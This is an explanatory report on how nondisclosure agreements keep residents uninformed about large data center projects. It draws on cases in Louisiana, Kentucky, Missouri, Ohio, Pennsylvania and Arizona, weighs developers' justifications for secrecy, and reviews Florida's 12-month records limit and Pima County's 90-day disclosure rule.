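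The Louisiana figure is larger and harder to interpret. The Gulf States Newsroom and Type Investigations found that elected officials there had signed at least 54 NDAs since early 2024, according to Michigan Public, but these cover all sorts of projects, and a single official can sign many. In Kentucky, for example, Mason County's top elected official, Judge-Executive Owen McNeill, said in July 2025 that he was under 12 to 14 NDAs at once, The Ledger Independent reported. The county was then considering a similar number of projects, in fields including manufacturing, health care and technology.

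The Virginia study would be hard to repeat in Kentucky. NBC News asked the city of Maysville, in Mason County, for its NDAs about a planned data center, and the city refused. NBC appealed, and the state's attorney general decided in *25-ORD-332* (2025) that the city could withhold the agreements themselves while the company's interest in Kentucky remained undisclosed. The city did not even have to release copies with the company's name blacked out. Researchers who rely on records requests will therefore find fewer NDAs in a state like Kentucky, even if officials there sign just as many.

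It is reasonable to guess from this evidence that most large projects involve an NDA, but it doesn't support applying the "four out of five" figure to the whole country.

### Boyce, Louisiana

Applied Digital, a Dallas-based developer, is building a $3.6 billion campus on 300 acres in Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people in Rapides Parish, Louisiana. The first phase will draw 300 MW.

Members of Louisiana Economic Development, the state agency that recruits businesses, signed NDAs with Applied Digital in December 2024. The company signed more in January 2026 with the England Economic and Industrial Development District, the state-created local board that negotiated the deal. Every member of the board signed one, as did the parish assessor and at least five state senators, according to Michigan Public's account of the records. Many of the people a worried resident might have called had therefore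 agreed to secrecy.

Residents started hearing rumors in late 2025. When they asked, officials said nothing or told them the details were confidential. The board approved the deal on April 23, 2026, at a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May, 17 months after the first NDAs. In June, residents packed a gym for a town hall and asked about water, power and the environment. Officials and company representatives said an outside study had found the environmental impact negligible, then acknowledged that they would not release it. People in the crowd booed, and some yelled, "They signed an NDA!"

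The NDAs were probably the main reason residents of Boyce knew so little. They referred to the project by code names, but Applied Digital signed under its own name, so a board member could otherwise have told residents which company was coming. It is less clear that an NDA explains the unreleased study, since a company can decline to publish its own research without one. Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, said that his company generally lets local officials decide how to involve the public, which is hard to reconcile with contracts that prohibited officials from releasing information. Some details may also have been undecided in December 2024, but the deal was finished by the time the board voted and could have been shown to residents then.

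The project went ahead, and operations could begin in mid-2027. Earlier disclosure might have let residents demand the environmental study before April 23, when the board could still have made releasing it a condition of approval, but it probably would not have stopped the data center. In West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, parish president Kenny Havard chose not to use NDAs for a $10 billion data center. The parish posted the water and power agreements, the land appraisals and the signed deal on its website. Residents still have concerns about water, noise and tax incentives, and the data center is being built anyway. West Feliciana is only one parish, and its project is different, but it is the closest available comparison to Boyce.

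### Mason County, Kentucky

In Mason County, a rural county of about 16,900 people on the Ohio River, the secrecy began with offers to buy land. Since the fall of 2024, county officials had been encouraging residents across a 5,000-acre area outside Maysville to sell, according to Forward Kentucky's *Kentucky county wants residents to sell their land*. In March 2025, three men offered Timothy Grosser, a doctor who raises cattle, $10 million for his 250-acre farm. One of them claimed to represent a "Fortune 100 company," one of the country's hundred largest by revenue, but would not name it or give his own name. He offered to share limited information about the project's purpose, timeline and size, but not the company's name, if Grosser signed an NDA. Grosser refused.

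The head of the county's industrial development authority told Kainz that 18 of the 20 residents who received offers had signed contracts to sell, which would take effect if the project proceeded. The Huddleston family signed for $60,000 an acre, then asked to get out of the contract and its confidentiality clause after neighbors told them the land was for a data center.

On July 15, 2025, resident Max Moran asked the members of the fiscal court, the elected governing body of a Kentucky county, whether they had signed NDAs for a data center. McNeill and two commissioners said yes, and a third said no. By August, officials were openly describing a data center "technology campus" worth more than $1 billion, but they still would not name the company. *Kentucky could be on the eve of a data center boom* (Niemeyer, 2025) reported that McNeill expected the company to come before planning officials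 without revealing its name.

Jennifer Setty-Botkin, who lives across the road from one of the sellers, filed a public records request on August 21 for the contracts, correspondence, impact studies and tax discussions. The county agreed to give her meeting minutes and withheld everything else, and the attorney general upheld the refusal a month later. The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-265* (2025) mentions that the county was under an NDA, but the decision rests on an exemption in the records law for documents about a business's prospective location, which applies until the business discloses its interest in the state. The county could therefore have withheld the same documents without the NDA. But the NDA also restricted what officials could say, and without it, a commissioner who knew the company's name could have answered Moran's questions about it.

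Maysville did not yet have some of the information that residents wanted. NBC News had also asked the city for assessments of the project's water and energy use. The city refused, and said only on appeal that it had none. The attorney general found that the city had violated the law by not admitting this at the start. The East Kentucky Power Cooperative, which runs a power plant nearby, already had a figure for the project's power demand. Its records from July 2025 describe a new customer wanting a 2.2 gigawatt (2,200 MW) data center load by 2031, about seven times the first phase at Boyce. Residents could learn how much electricity the data center would use about a year before they learned whose it was.

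The planning commission held a hearing on March 25, 2026, on rezoning 28 properties, about 2,080 acres in all. Hank Graddy, the lawyer for a residents' group called We Are Mason County, asked the data center's lawyer, Tanner Nichols, who the builder was. Nichols replied, "A Fortune 50 tech company," and refused to give the name when Graddy asked for it (Snyder, 2026, *Grassroots organization announces plans to file suit against Mason County data center*). The data center's side could have named the company at any time, so Nichols's refusal had nothing to do with what officials had signed.

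The company, which turned out to be Meta, didn't need a shell company for the rezoning either, because the county's industrial development authority submitted the application. In September 2025, the county had assured the attorney general that any application for a zoning change would "certainly require disclosure" under the records law. The application was public, but it didn't reveal the company's name. The county gave final approval to the rezoning on May 22, 2026 (Snyder, 2026, *Mason County gives final approval on rezoning properties for data center construction*). The company was still anonymous and hadn't committed to building.

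Meta's name became public in mid-October, nearly two years after the proposal began. The fiscal court approved three agreements with the company the same week, according to Tate's *Meta is behind Mason County data center project* (2026). Residents therefore had almost no time to consider the terms knowing that the company was Meta. Meta would provide $130 million in water, wastewater, road and public safety improvements, according to WinCity Voices' opinion column *Data center plans demand public scrutiny* (2026). Meta would also pay no local property tax on the project for 40 years.

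The tax break works through a bond deal in which the county formally buys the buildings and equipment and leases them back to Meta. Kentucky's constitution exempts government property from property tax. Bailey (2026), in *Meta Data Center Receiving Approximately $50 Million a Year in Tax Breaks*, estimates that Meta would otherwise owe the county and its schools about $59 million a year on the first building once it is finished and equipped. Meta will instead pay about $7 million, roughly $5 million to the county and $2 million to the schools. The agreement also guarantees the schools at least $10 million a year from a separate tax on utility bills. Bailey writes for a policy group that had already warned about similar tax deals, and the estimated $50 million annual loss assumes that Meta would have built in Mason County without the break. If Meta would have built elsewhere, the county could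 not have collected that money anyway.

In September 2025, the county's position was that the company had not chosen a site, and some terms of this tax deal may not have been settled until shortly before the vote, so it would be unfair to say that the NDAs hid the deal for two years. The state's share of the incentives was still open even after the announcement. *Beshear says state will closely review tax incentives for Meta data center* (Czar, 2026) reports that Governor Andy Beshear said the state would examine them closely. Officials did, however, know the company's identity while they were asking residents to sell land and rezone farms.

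Knowing the company's name probably wouldn't have changed the rezoning. By May, residents had known for nine months that the project was a data center, and most of those who spoke at the March hearing opposed it, but the county approved it anyway. The residents' lawsuit doesn't depend on the name either, since they argue that the county's zoning plan doesn't specify where data centers can go, or how many. The name is more likely to have affected the tax deal. If residents and the school district had known a few months earlier that they were dealing with Meta, they could have studied what it had paid other communities and pressed for more. The landowners might have gained most of all. A farmer who knows that one of the world's richest companies wants the field can hold out for a higher price or, like the Huddlestons, decide not to sell for a data center at all.

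### St. Charles, Missouri

In St. Charles, secrecy seems to have helped defeat "Project Cumulus," a data center planned for 440 acres. The proposal came from Spark Innovations LLC, which residents believed was a shell company for a larger technology firm. Mayor Dan Borgmeyer, who was under an NDA, told Kainz that he had pleaded with the developers for months to let him share details and that they had refused, citing competition.

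Thousands of residents organized against the plan, and its backers withdrew without the larger company identifying itself. In August 2025, St. Charles became the first city in the country to ban data center construction for a year.

The NDA kept Mayor Borgmeyer from telling St. Charles residents what he knew about the project's backer. The backer's name was also missing from the filings, which listed only an LLC called Spark Innovations. If the city had refused to sign the NDA, Borgmeyer could have told residents what he knew, but the filings would still have shown only the LLC. The developers might also have told him less.

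Earlier disclosure might have spared the developers some of the distrust, but it probably would not have saved the project, because residents also fight data centers whose owners they know. In Anthony Township, Pennsylvania, Craig High refused to sign an NDA with Talen Energy. The company pushed ahead openly enough that everyone knew it was behind the plan, yet county officials have repeatedly voted against the rezoning. Huangpu also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which nearly three-quarters of Pennsylvanians said they would oppose a data center in their community. In St. Charles, disclosure could have saved everyone some months by starting the revolt sooner, without changing the outcome.

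An NDA can also hide who owns a shell company. Officials in Piqua, Ohio, confirmed that their city had signed one with a developer called J5 LLC that forbade them to reveal J5's owner. The city commission fast-tracked the project by emergency resolution and approved a tax abatement while residents still didn't know whose it was. Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* traced J5 to Meta through one line in its corporate filings. Fortune (2026) reports that commissioners in Richland Parish, Louisiana, approved tax breaks in July 2024 for Laidley LLC, which also turned out to be a Meta affiliate. It also reports that only 11 states disclose which companies receive data center tax breaks, so in the other states a company's name can stay out of the subsidy records even after the building opens.

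Property records sometimes reveal the company behind a project. Larry Padora, the Schuylkill County commissioner who signed an NDA about a data center in Kline Township, Pennsylvania, said everybody knew the end user was Amazon once it had bought the land and the deed was filed. Residents learned the name while they could still act on it, since in mid-August 2026 the township's planning commission was still reviewing the plan and the supervisors had not voted.

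## Why do developers ask for secrecy, and how well do their reasons hold up?

Amazon already owned the land by the time residents of Kline Township could read its name on a deed, so one of the main reasons for hiding a buyer's name no longer applied. Most of the reasons developers give similarly justify keeping only some facts secret, and only for a while, but NDAs often cover nearly everything for years.

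Several of the fullest defenses of secrecy are letters that business groups and officials sent to Maryland's legislature in March 2026 about Senate Bill 853. The bill would have stopped public officials from signing NDAs with companies looking for a place to build or expand. Garofalo (2026), who directs state and local policy at the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against corporate power, wrote a detailed letter arguing against secrecy.

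### Land prices

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, told Huangpu that when others know a company is looking at a site, "it can affect land prices." In a letter quoted in the Minnesota Legislature's *Nondisclosure agreements could become no-nos for municipalities*, Jonathan Cotter of the Minnesota Chamber of Commerce wrote that landowners raise their asking prices once they know who the developer is, and that projects that need several parcels are "particularly vulnerable to speculation." NAIOP Maryland (2026), which represents about 700 commercial real estate companies, said counties also rely on confidential negotiations to assemble land and keep speculators from driving up prices.

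The economic argument for secrecy is sound, and an example with invented numbers shows how much it can justify. Suppose a developer wants ten neighboring farms of 50 acres each and can't build without all ten. It offers $1 million per farm, or $10 million in total. Its next-best site would cost $25 million more overall, so it will pay up to $35 million for these farms. An owner who learns that a large data center is coming will ask for $3 million.

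The developer needs six months to sign options with all ten owners. An option gives the buyer the right to buy at a fixed price before a set date. The developer applies for rezoning in month 12, and the county votes on the rezoning and a tax break in month 15.

| When the public learns of the project | Total price of the land | Extra cost to the developer | Notice before the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
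| Month 0, before any owner has signed | $30 million | $20 million | 15 months |
| Month 3, after six owners have signed | $18 million | $8 million | 12 months |
| Month 6, after all ten have signed | $10 million | None | 9 months |
| Month 12, with the rezoning application | $10 million | None | 3 months |

Disclosure before the owners sign is expensive, and it could be worse than the table shows. If the tenth owner learned the news after the other nine had signed, that owner could hold out for as much as $26 million, because the developer would still rather pay than move. If all ten owners asked for $3.6 million each, the total would be $36 million, so the developer would leave and nobody would sell.

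But the extra $20 million would go to ten local landowners, who are part of the community. Hiding the developer's identity from them lets the developer keep that money, and a public official who promises to help is taking the developer's side against constituents. Mason County's officials were in roughly this position when they encouraged farmers to sell.

Once all ten owners have signed, disclosure no longer affects the price of the land. Announcing the project in month 6 instead of month 12 would then give residents six more months to study it. Suppose they use the time to examine the $100 million tax break and persuade the county to cut it by 5%. The public would gain $5 million, and the developer would lose the same amount. The developer therefore still has a reason to keep quiet until month 12, but the reason is to protect the tax break rather than to keep land prices down.

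In practice, an option can expire before the developer uses it, and the developer may later want more land for a substation or a second phase. Even so, Meta's name stayed secret until October 2026, although most of the Mason County owners who received offers had signed by the end of 2025.

Land is also a small part of the cost of a large data center. At the $60,000 an acre that one Mason County family accepted, the 300 acres in Boyce, Louisiana, would have cost $18 million, or 0.5% of a $3.6 billion project. Tripling the price would raise that to 1.5%. The argument is stronger for a developer with no end user, who buys land, gets it rezoned and resells it, because land may be most of what that developer spends.

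This reason covers the buyer's name, the parcels it wants, and probably the existence of the project, since news of any large data center could raise prices. It runs out when the last owner signs. The secret may not last even that long. Stacie McDonald, whose marketing firm helps developers communicate with residents, said at a conference in November that workers on a site "tell the whole town," according to Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*

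### Rivals, trade secrets and security

Diorio also argues that a competitor who learns which site a company is considering gains insight into its business plan. He says restaurants and big-box retailers use NDAs for the same reason. NAIOP Maryland says companies comparing sites have to share information with officials, including customer contracts, demand forecasts and weak points in their supply chains. Data center companies also share electrical designs, fiber-optic cable routes and known security vulnerabilities, which could help someone attack the building.

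A company has good reason to keep these documents private, and security plans need to stay private for as long as the building is there. Critics don't seem to dispute this. Garofalo told Maryland's legislators that "no one is asking that trade secrets be made public." He objects that NDAs almost always cover far more, often including the company's identity.

Most of the facts that critics want released would not tell an intruder how to get into a data center. In *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, written for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Noël lists the minimum that should be disclosed: who will build and run the data center, how many buildings there will be and how large, how much water and energy they will use, where the power will come from, what incentives the company wants, and how much noise and light to expect. In *Prohibit Trade-Secret Exemptions From Public-Disclosure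 Laws*, the AI Now Institute asks Congress to specify that companies can't claim trade secrecy for information they supply in an application, such as projected energy and water use and the value of tax breaks.

The two lists overlap on energy. The Maryland Tech Council (2026), a technology trade association, includes "energy usage projections" among the information it says companies need to protect. A rival could use a site's projected load to estimate how much computing the company plans to add, and when. But a rival would learn much less from a single total in megawatts than from a detailed profile of how the servers draw power, and residents need that total to judge how the project could affect the local grid. In Kentucky, a power cooperative's records mentioned a 2,200 MW data center more than a year before anyone named Meta, and Meta still signed its agreements with the county.

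Secrecy about water use is harder to justify. *How to Rein in Big Tech's Secret Data Center Deals* (Garofalo, 2025) reports that operators in several states have successfully argued that NDAs protecting proprietary information should cover their water and power use. A cooling system may contain trade secrets, but it draws on a shared water supply, and local officials can't judge whether that supply is adequate without knowing how much water the system uses in total.

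Companies also probably don't need an NDA to protect real trade secrets. The Maryland Department of Commerce (2026) declines to sign NDAs that companies draft and offers its own, which only refers to the state's public records law. That law requires agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the state generally lets the business judge what qualifies. A company therefore gets most of the protection of an NDA without any further promise from the state.

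A records law governs documents, so a careless official could still describe a cooling design to a rival in conversation. An NDA limited to marked technical documents would cover such disclosures. Kenny Havard, who runs West Feliciana Parish, draws a similar line. He told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public, that an NDA might be necessary if a company shares proprietary information, but that land sales and tax incentives "should be out in the open."

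Three of the largest companies have said they can do without NDAs with local governments. Microsoft dropped them in March 2026 and Amazon in October, and OpenAI made the same pledge in the week of the November elections, with a narrow exception for confidential business information. Saxena notes that the pledges don't always cover partners and contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin is still covered by two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. The companies were also under public pressure, so they may have given up secrecy that was still useful to them. But if it were seriously dangerous for rivals to know about a site, three competitors probably wouldn't have accepted that risk within nine months of each other.

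### Inside information

Wes Cummins, the chief executive of Applied Digital, says securities law is the main reason his company uses NDAs. The company is publicly traded, and he told NPR that a potential new campus counts as "material non-public information," meaning undisclosed information that could matter to investors. Someone who trades on such information in breach of a duty of confidence can be guilty of insider trading. Cummins said local officials often don't understand these rules, so the NDA protects them from breaking the law unknowingly. He also admitted that the agreements feel "sneaky to people" and said he would love to stop using them.

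The Maryland Department of Commerce makes a related argument, that publicly traded companies face strict requirements on when they announce an expansion and report it to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The department doesn't cite a rule.

Selective disclosure is a real concern, especially for a company much smaller than Amazon or Meta, where one $3.6 billion campus could move the share price. But the danger is that some people know while others don't, so a company can remove it by telling everyone at once. Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a company that gives material information to market professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, generally has to publish it too. The rule makes an exception for people who have agreed to keep the information confidential, which may be why lawyers ask for NDAs. So a company can either use an NDA or announce the project,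 and nothing in the rule favors the NDA.

NDAs are also weak protection against insider trading. Signing one doesn't teach an official the rules, and a promise of confidentiality can itself create the duty that makes a later trade illegal. KPEL's *As SpaceX Nears a Vermilion Parish Deal* reports that Julia Letlow, a member of Congress from Louisiana, signed an NDA with Meta's affiliate Laidley LLC in June 2024 and began buying Meta and Nvidia stock within months. She disclosed the trades more than a year later, though the legal deadline is 45 days. Her spokesperson said that she didn't direct the trades or know about them, and that the NDA played no role. KPEL's account doesn't show that anyone used inside information, but the NDA evidently didn't prevent trades in Meta stock.

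A written warning and a temporary bar on trading the company's shares would address Cummins's concern more directly. At most, his reason covers facts that would move the share price, such as the company's name and the size of the project. It hardly explains keeping water use secret. Another weakness is that it justifies secrecy until the company makes an announcement, and the company picks the date.

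### Projects that may never happen

Local governments make a more practical argument. Conduit Street's *NDA Confidentiality Agreements a Critical Tool To Protect Economic Development* (2026), a post by the Maryland Association of Counties, notes that projects often begin long before any announcement, while businesses "quietly evaluate potential locations." Many of these projects are never built. A company may consider several counties for one data center. Mason County's top official was bound by a dozen or more NDAs at once. If he had announced every inquiry, residents would have spent a lot of time worrying about projects that would never be built.

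Defenders of NDAs differ on when this early stage ends. NAIOP Maryland writes that NDAs apply only to exploratory talks, and that a project's terms become public once the company has picked a community and moves into permitting, incentive agreements and final approvals. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce (2026) writes of transparency "once agreements are finalized," and the counties' association, MACo, uses similar wording in its testimony. If residents learn about an agreement only once it is final, it is too late for them to change it.

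These projects haven't gone the way NAIOP Maryland describes, though its version would satisfy many critics. Officials in Rosemount and Mason County gave Meta key approvals before its name was public. In Pine Island, Minnesota, a city of nearly 4,000 people, discussions about what turned out to be a Google data center began in late 2023. A resident, Aubree Derksen, told legislators that the public found out in September 2025, four months before the city gave its approval in January 2026, the Minnesota Legislature reported.

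A sensible time to end secrecy would be when a developer asks for something only the public can give, such as a rezoning, a tax break or a water supply. By then the project is serious enough to concern residents, even if it might still fail. The two sides are closer on this than they appear in their letters. Diorio told Huangpu that he could see limiting how long NDAs last or which topics they cover, and being "more upfront" once a company decides to proceed. Garofalo recommends 90 days' public notice before a vote, with the documents posted, and Pima County, Arizona, has adopted a similar rule.

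None of these reasons explains why a company would stay anonymous through a public hearing on land it already has under contract. The most likely explanation is that it expects opposition. Garofalo, citing a 2018 BuzzFeed News article, writes that Google has admitted that the purpose of these NDAs is to prevent public input. That is an opponent's summary of what Google said, and other companies may have other motives. But Noël reports that seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centers in their communities, so developers have good reason to expect opposition. Craig High, the Pennsylvania supervisor who refused to sign, thinks companies use the quiet period to build "an artificial momentum" that residents can't stop by the time they hear about the project. Companies understandably want to avoid a fight, but that doesn't give public officials a reason to help them.

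### Losing projects to other states

Officials who recruit employers worry most about competition. Michigan Public quotes Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana's economic development agency, as saying that "without NDAs, our work, frankly, just doesn't happen." The Maryland Tech Council wrote that, in its experience, the consultants who help companies choose sites would tell clients to avoid a state that couldn't keep negotiations confidential. NAIOP Maryland said companies would drop Maryland at the outset. Even the Maryland Department of Commerce, which believed its own practice would comply with the bill, feared that the bill's message would have a "chilling effect."

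In their Maryland letters, neither these three organizations nor the state chamber names a project that a disclosure rule drove away. That is only limited evidence that such rules don't deter projects. Delaware's ban is only months old, so there have been few such rules to test, and a company that rules out a state because of one has no reason to announce it.

The closest evidence suggests that projects can go ahead without NDAs. West Feliciana Parish got a $10 billion data center without them, in the same state where Bourgeois says the work can't happen otherwise. Secrecy can also turn local officials against a project. In Mooresville, North Carolina, commissioners refused to support a $30 billion project because they didn't know which company was behind it, according to the AI Now Institute. A ban should matter little to Microsoft, Amazon or OpenAI when they negotiate for themselves, since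 they say they no longer ask localities for NDAs.

Many companies seem unlikely to give up a good site over an NDA. A data center that needs hundreds of megawatts can go only where a utility can supply them, and few such places also have land for sale and a willing county. A ban is more likely to matter when two sites are nearly equal. A state that acts alone takes that risk, but no state would be at a disadvantage if they all banned NDAs together. States have occasionally made similar agreements. Kansas and Missouri agreed in 2019 to stop paying companies to move across their shared border in the Kansas City area, after spending $350 million over ten years for a net gain of 1,500 jobs, according to Texas McCombs' *Tax Giveaways Create More Jobs When Someone's Watching*.

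Bourgeois also argues that her agency uses NDAs "to be more forthcoming," because companies that trust the confidentiality let more people into the talks. According to The Lens' *‘A muzzle on elected officials’* (2026), legislators and other state agencies join early discussions under the agency's standard NDA, and some companies then add their own for the more sensitive details. Meta required everyone in the negotiations over its Richland Parish data center to sign one. KPEL reports that state senator Jeremy Stine has defended the practice by saying that the governor's office used to handle these negotiations alone.

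Legislators who know about a deal can at least question it, which is better than nobody outside the governor's office knowing. But they can't tell voters what they've learned. Deanna Noël of Public Citizen told Huangpu that an official who signs an NDA is "suddenly accountable to the corporation and not to the voters." Some legislators now seem to agree. Three Republican senators and a Democratic representative in Louisiana have asked the agency to cancel their NDAs.

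### Does secrecy raise what the public pays?

Secrecy could plausibly lead a town to offer more than it needs to, because a company negotiating with several towns knows every offer while each town knows only its own. McDonald, the developers' consultant, told the November conference that an NDA keeps competing towns from learning which properties a developer is considering. A town may therefore not know whom it is bidding against, and it could raise its offer to beat a rival offer that doesn't exist. David Cuillier, who directs a freedom-of-information project at the University of Florida, argues that companies control information closely to gain this sort of advantage, according to Michigan Public.

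Slattery (2025), in *Bidding for Firms*, modeled state subsidy offers as an English auction, in which bidders keep raising their offers until only one is left. She found that competition increased total welfare by less than 5% compared with a ban on subsidies, and that companies captured all of the gains. Microeconomic Insights' *Bidding for Firms*, a summary of her work, puts the transfer to companies at $40 billion, for $13 billion in gains. About half the firms would have chosen other locations without subsidies, which is in tension with Garofalo's claim that most incentives don't affect where companies locate.

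Slattery's results show that states overpay when they compete, but they don't show that secrecy is the cause. Bidders in an English auction can normally see how high the price has gone, and the states in her model still gave away everything they stood to gain. If she is right, a county that could see every rival offer might pay just as much.

Nathan Jensen and Calvin Thrall requested records on 164 companies with grants from the Texas Enterprise Fund, which pays companies to locate in the state. They reported in ProMarket (2021) that 45 companies challenged the request. Companies that had publicly failed to create their promised jobs were less likely to object. The most likely to object were those that had quietly amended their agreements, usually to lower the number of jobs or push back the deadline. Trade secrets don't explain that pattern very well. It looks more like companies were hiding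 easier terms, under which taxpayers got less for their money than the original agreements promised.

Rules that force governments to disclose their subsidies have had mixed results. *Tax Subsidy Disclosure and Local Economic Effects* (de Simone, Lester and Raghunandan, 2025) compared states with different disclosure laws, using 48,243 subsidies granted between 2008 and 2015. Laws that made the granting agency report to other state agencies helped. Governments with such laws could have given 1.2 to 1.7 fewer subsidies per county for the same employment, saving $419 million to $594 million in total. Laws that required disclosure to the public did little, because governments switched to types of incentive that the laws didn't cover or posted out-of-date information. However, the average subsidy in the sample was $330,000, and Mason County's tax break for Meta may be worth 150 times that every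 year. Residents who ignore a small tax credit might still turn out in large numbers for a meeting about a data center.

In *Does Transparency Improve Public Policy?*, Thrall and Jensen tested whether tax incentives fell after a 2015 accounting standard, GASB 77, required local governments to report the taxes they give up in incentive deals. They found no measurable drop among cities of at least 50,000 people. But they compared the eight months before the standard came out in August 2015 with the eight months after, and the standard applied only to reporting periods beginning after December 15 of that year. Their comparison therefore ended before cities had published a full year's figures, so it could detect whether officials changed their behavior in advance but not how voters reacted to the published figures.

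A later study, *The Effect of Tax Abatement Disclosure on Municipal Financing* (Li, Weng and colleagues, 2026), found that counties required to follow the same standard could then borrow at interest rates about 0.19 percentage points lower than counties that weren't. On a $10 million bond, that saves about $19,000 a year. This is probably because lenders charge more when they can't tell how much tax revenue a county has promised away.

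None of these studies compares deals made under NDAs with deals made in the open, and most of the disclosure they examine comes after the deal, when residents can no longer change it. The evidence is consistent with secrecy raising costs for the public, and the bargaining logic makes this likely in at least some cases, but nobody has measured by how much.

Much of the public cost also comes from programs that aren't secret. Texas exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax under a published law, with no cap on the total. In 2023 the state comptroller expected the exemption to cost $130 million in 2025, but Garofalo puts the actual figure at $1 billion. A ban on NDAs would not have changed the law's terms.

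## What other limits on secrecy have states and counties tried?

In 2026, Florida's legislature considered a ban much like Delaware's but instead reduced the time a company can keep its data center plans out of public records from two years to one. Pima County, Arizona, shortened its NDAs and must disclose a project's details 90 days before a vote. A New Jersey bill would deny permits to developers that use NDAs, while bills in Michigan and Ohio would fine officials who sign them. California did not restrict NDAs but required developers to disclose how much water they expect to use. Some of these measures would not get the information to residents before officials decide on a project.

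### Florida's 12-month limit

Florida lets companies keep their plans secret without an NDA. Before signing an incentive agreement, a company can ask an economic development agency in writing to keep its "plans, intentions, or interests" in the state confidential. That information is exempt from the public records law for 12 months, or until someone discloses it. A business that is still considering Florida can ask for another 12 months. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), better known as Senate Bill 484, removes that extension for data centers.

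The state Senate had wanted a much stricter law. An earlier text of the bill, the Florida Senate's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), would have barred state and local agencies from signing any contract that restricted what they could tell the public about a potential data center. Any such contract would have been void, and the public body or official responsible could have faced a fine of up to $1,000. This ban was broader than Delaware's because it had no size threshold and applied to private companies acting on an agency's behalf. The Senate unanimously approved a version with the ban on February 26, according to the Florida Municipal Electric Association's *House Waters Down, Passes Bill Restricting Data Centers*.

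The Florida House removed the ban from the bill on March 11. Technology companies disliked the ban more than any other part of the bill, according to the Miami Herald's *Florida lawmakers water down data center bill restrictions*. Griff Griffitts, who sponsored the House version, said proprietary information could come out while companies were choosing sites. The House also deleted a duty to disclose that a project involves a data center, according to the Florida Senate's *House Message Summary* (2026). Griffitts's reason doesn't explain that deletion, because disclosing that a project involves a data center reveals nothing about how a company's equipment works.

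Two days later, on the last day of the session, the Senate accepted the weaker bill. The vote was 31 to 6, according to The Capitolist's *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users* (2026). Many senators said they were disappointed, but one of them, Carlos Guillermo Smith, feared that without a bill data centers would not be regulated at all. The Miami Herald's *How Florida aims to protect consumers from data centers. See the details* reports that the bill's sponsor, Bryan Avila, promised to take up the issue of NDAs again next session. Governor Ron DeSantis signed the bill on May 7, and the new time limit took effect on July 1.

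The law's exemption for data center development agreements lapses after 12 months. Residents can then request the records if they know the records exist, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish them. The North Dakota Legislature's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026), a July memo surveying laws around the country, overstates the law by describing it as requiring public disclosure of the agreements after 12 months. Agencies can still sign NDAs, and companies can still rely on other exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

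Florida's 12 months start when the agency receives the company's request, whatever stage the project has reached. In Boyce, Louisiana, where the state's recruiters signed NDAs with Applied Digital in December 2024, a 12-month limit would have opened the records about four months before the local board's vote, and a 24-month limit about eight months after it. In Rosemount, Minnesota, Florida's rule would have opened the records too late for the hearing. If Meta's 12 months had started when the city signed its NDA in July 2022, they would have ended seven months after the planning commission approved the development plan.

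A Florida company can keep its plans confidential after it has its incentives. Once the agency issues a final order for the project, the exemption can continue for up to 180 days, but not beyond the original 12 months. A company that gets its order in month five could keep its plans confidential until about month eleven. The act doesn't specify whether a new request, to another agency or by another shell company, would start a new 12-month period.

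Residents may learn about water use sooner. A data center of 50 MW or more that wants at least 100,000 gallons a day must list all its water sources and amounts in its permit application. Regulators must hold a hearing before approving a water permit for a data center of that size. The confidentiality rule covers information that economic development agencies hold, so it shouldn't keep these applications secret.

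### Pima County after Project Blue

Pima County changed its rules because of Project Blue, the data center campus near Tucson. In 2023 the county promised to keep Amazon Web Services' role secret for five years. According to the Arizona Daily Star, the county signed another NDA in June 2024, an extendable 18-month agreement with the "business prospect" representing the project. In June 2025 the county's supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell the 290-acre site to the developer, Beale Infrastructure. The public learned only in July that Amazon was the expected end user.

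Beale had wanted the city of Tucson to annex the land so that the project could use city water. Residents protested, and in August the city unanimously refused. Beale had indicated that it would drop the purchase without annexation, but later that month it and Tucson Electric Power asked state regulators to approve an electricity supply of 286 MW by 2028. More than 75 people came to the supervisors' meeting on September 2 to oppose the project, and nobody spoke in favor of it. The supervisors adopted a new policy on NDAs that day by 4 votes to 1 (Arizona Luminaria, *Pima County votes to change two policies about NDAs*, 2025).

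Under the new policy, an NDA lasts 180 days, but the county can extend it. Every quarter, staff must give the supervisors a confidential list of NDAs and a confidential report on each project's scope and end user. The county must also disclose a project's details, including the companies' names, at least 90 days before any county public body votes on it.

The 90-day rule probably matters more than the 180-day term, because an extension can't postpone disclosure past the 90-day deadline. Had the rule applied to Project Blue, the county would have had to name Amazon by about March 2025 or delay the land sale. By contrast, residents of Doña Ana County, New Mexico, had four days to read the proposed tax agreements for Project Jupiter. The Arizona Daily Star reports that supervisors for and against Project Blue have said the new policy would not allow another agreement like Amazon's.

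Under the policy, supervisors are also told whom the county is negotiating with. Jennifer Allen, a supervisor who opposed Project Blue, had complained that the Amazon agreement kept information even from policymakers. Supervisors may still have to keep what they learn from their constituents until the 90 days begin. The rule applies only to votes by county bodies, so it would not have covered Tucson's decision on annexation or the state regulators' decision on electricity.

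Steve Christy, the only supervisor to vote no, called the proposal a "farce" and said the county should have consulted more businesses. He worried that it would make companies think Pima County was "not open for business." Another supervisor, Andrés Cano, replied that businesses had had a week to object and that the regional chamber of commerce had not opposed the policy. A week is short, but the chamber's lack of opposition is some evidence that businesses could accept the policy. Maryland's business groups, by contrast, opposed a full ban.

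The supervisors reopened the policy in the summer of 2026. Arizona had just passed a three-year moratorium on tax breaks for data centers, and developers filed 113 applications in the two weeks before it took effect, Arizona Luminaria reported. Allen wanted the county to be ready if some of those projects came to Pima. In September the board voted 4 to 1 to extend the policy from economic development projects to "other land development projects." Without that change, a developer that needed only a rezoning might have argued that the policy didn't apply.

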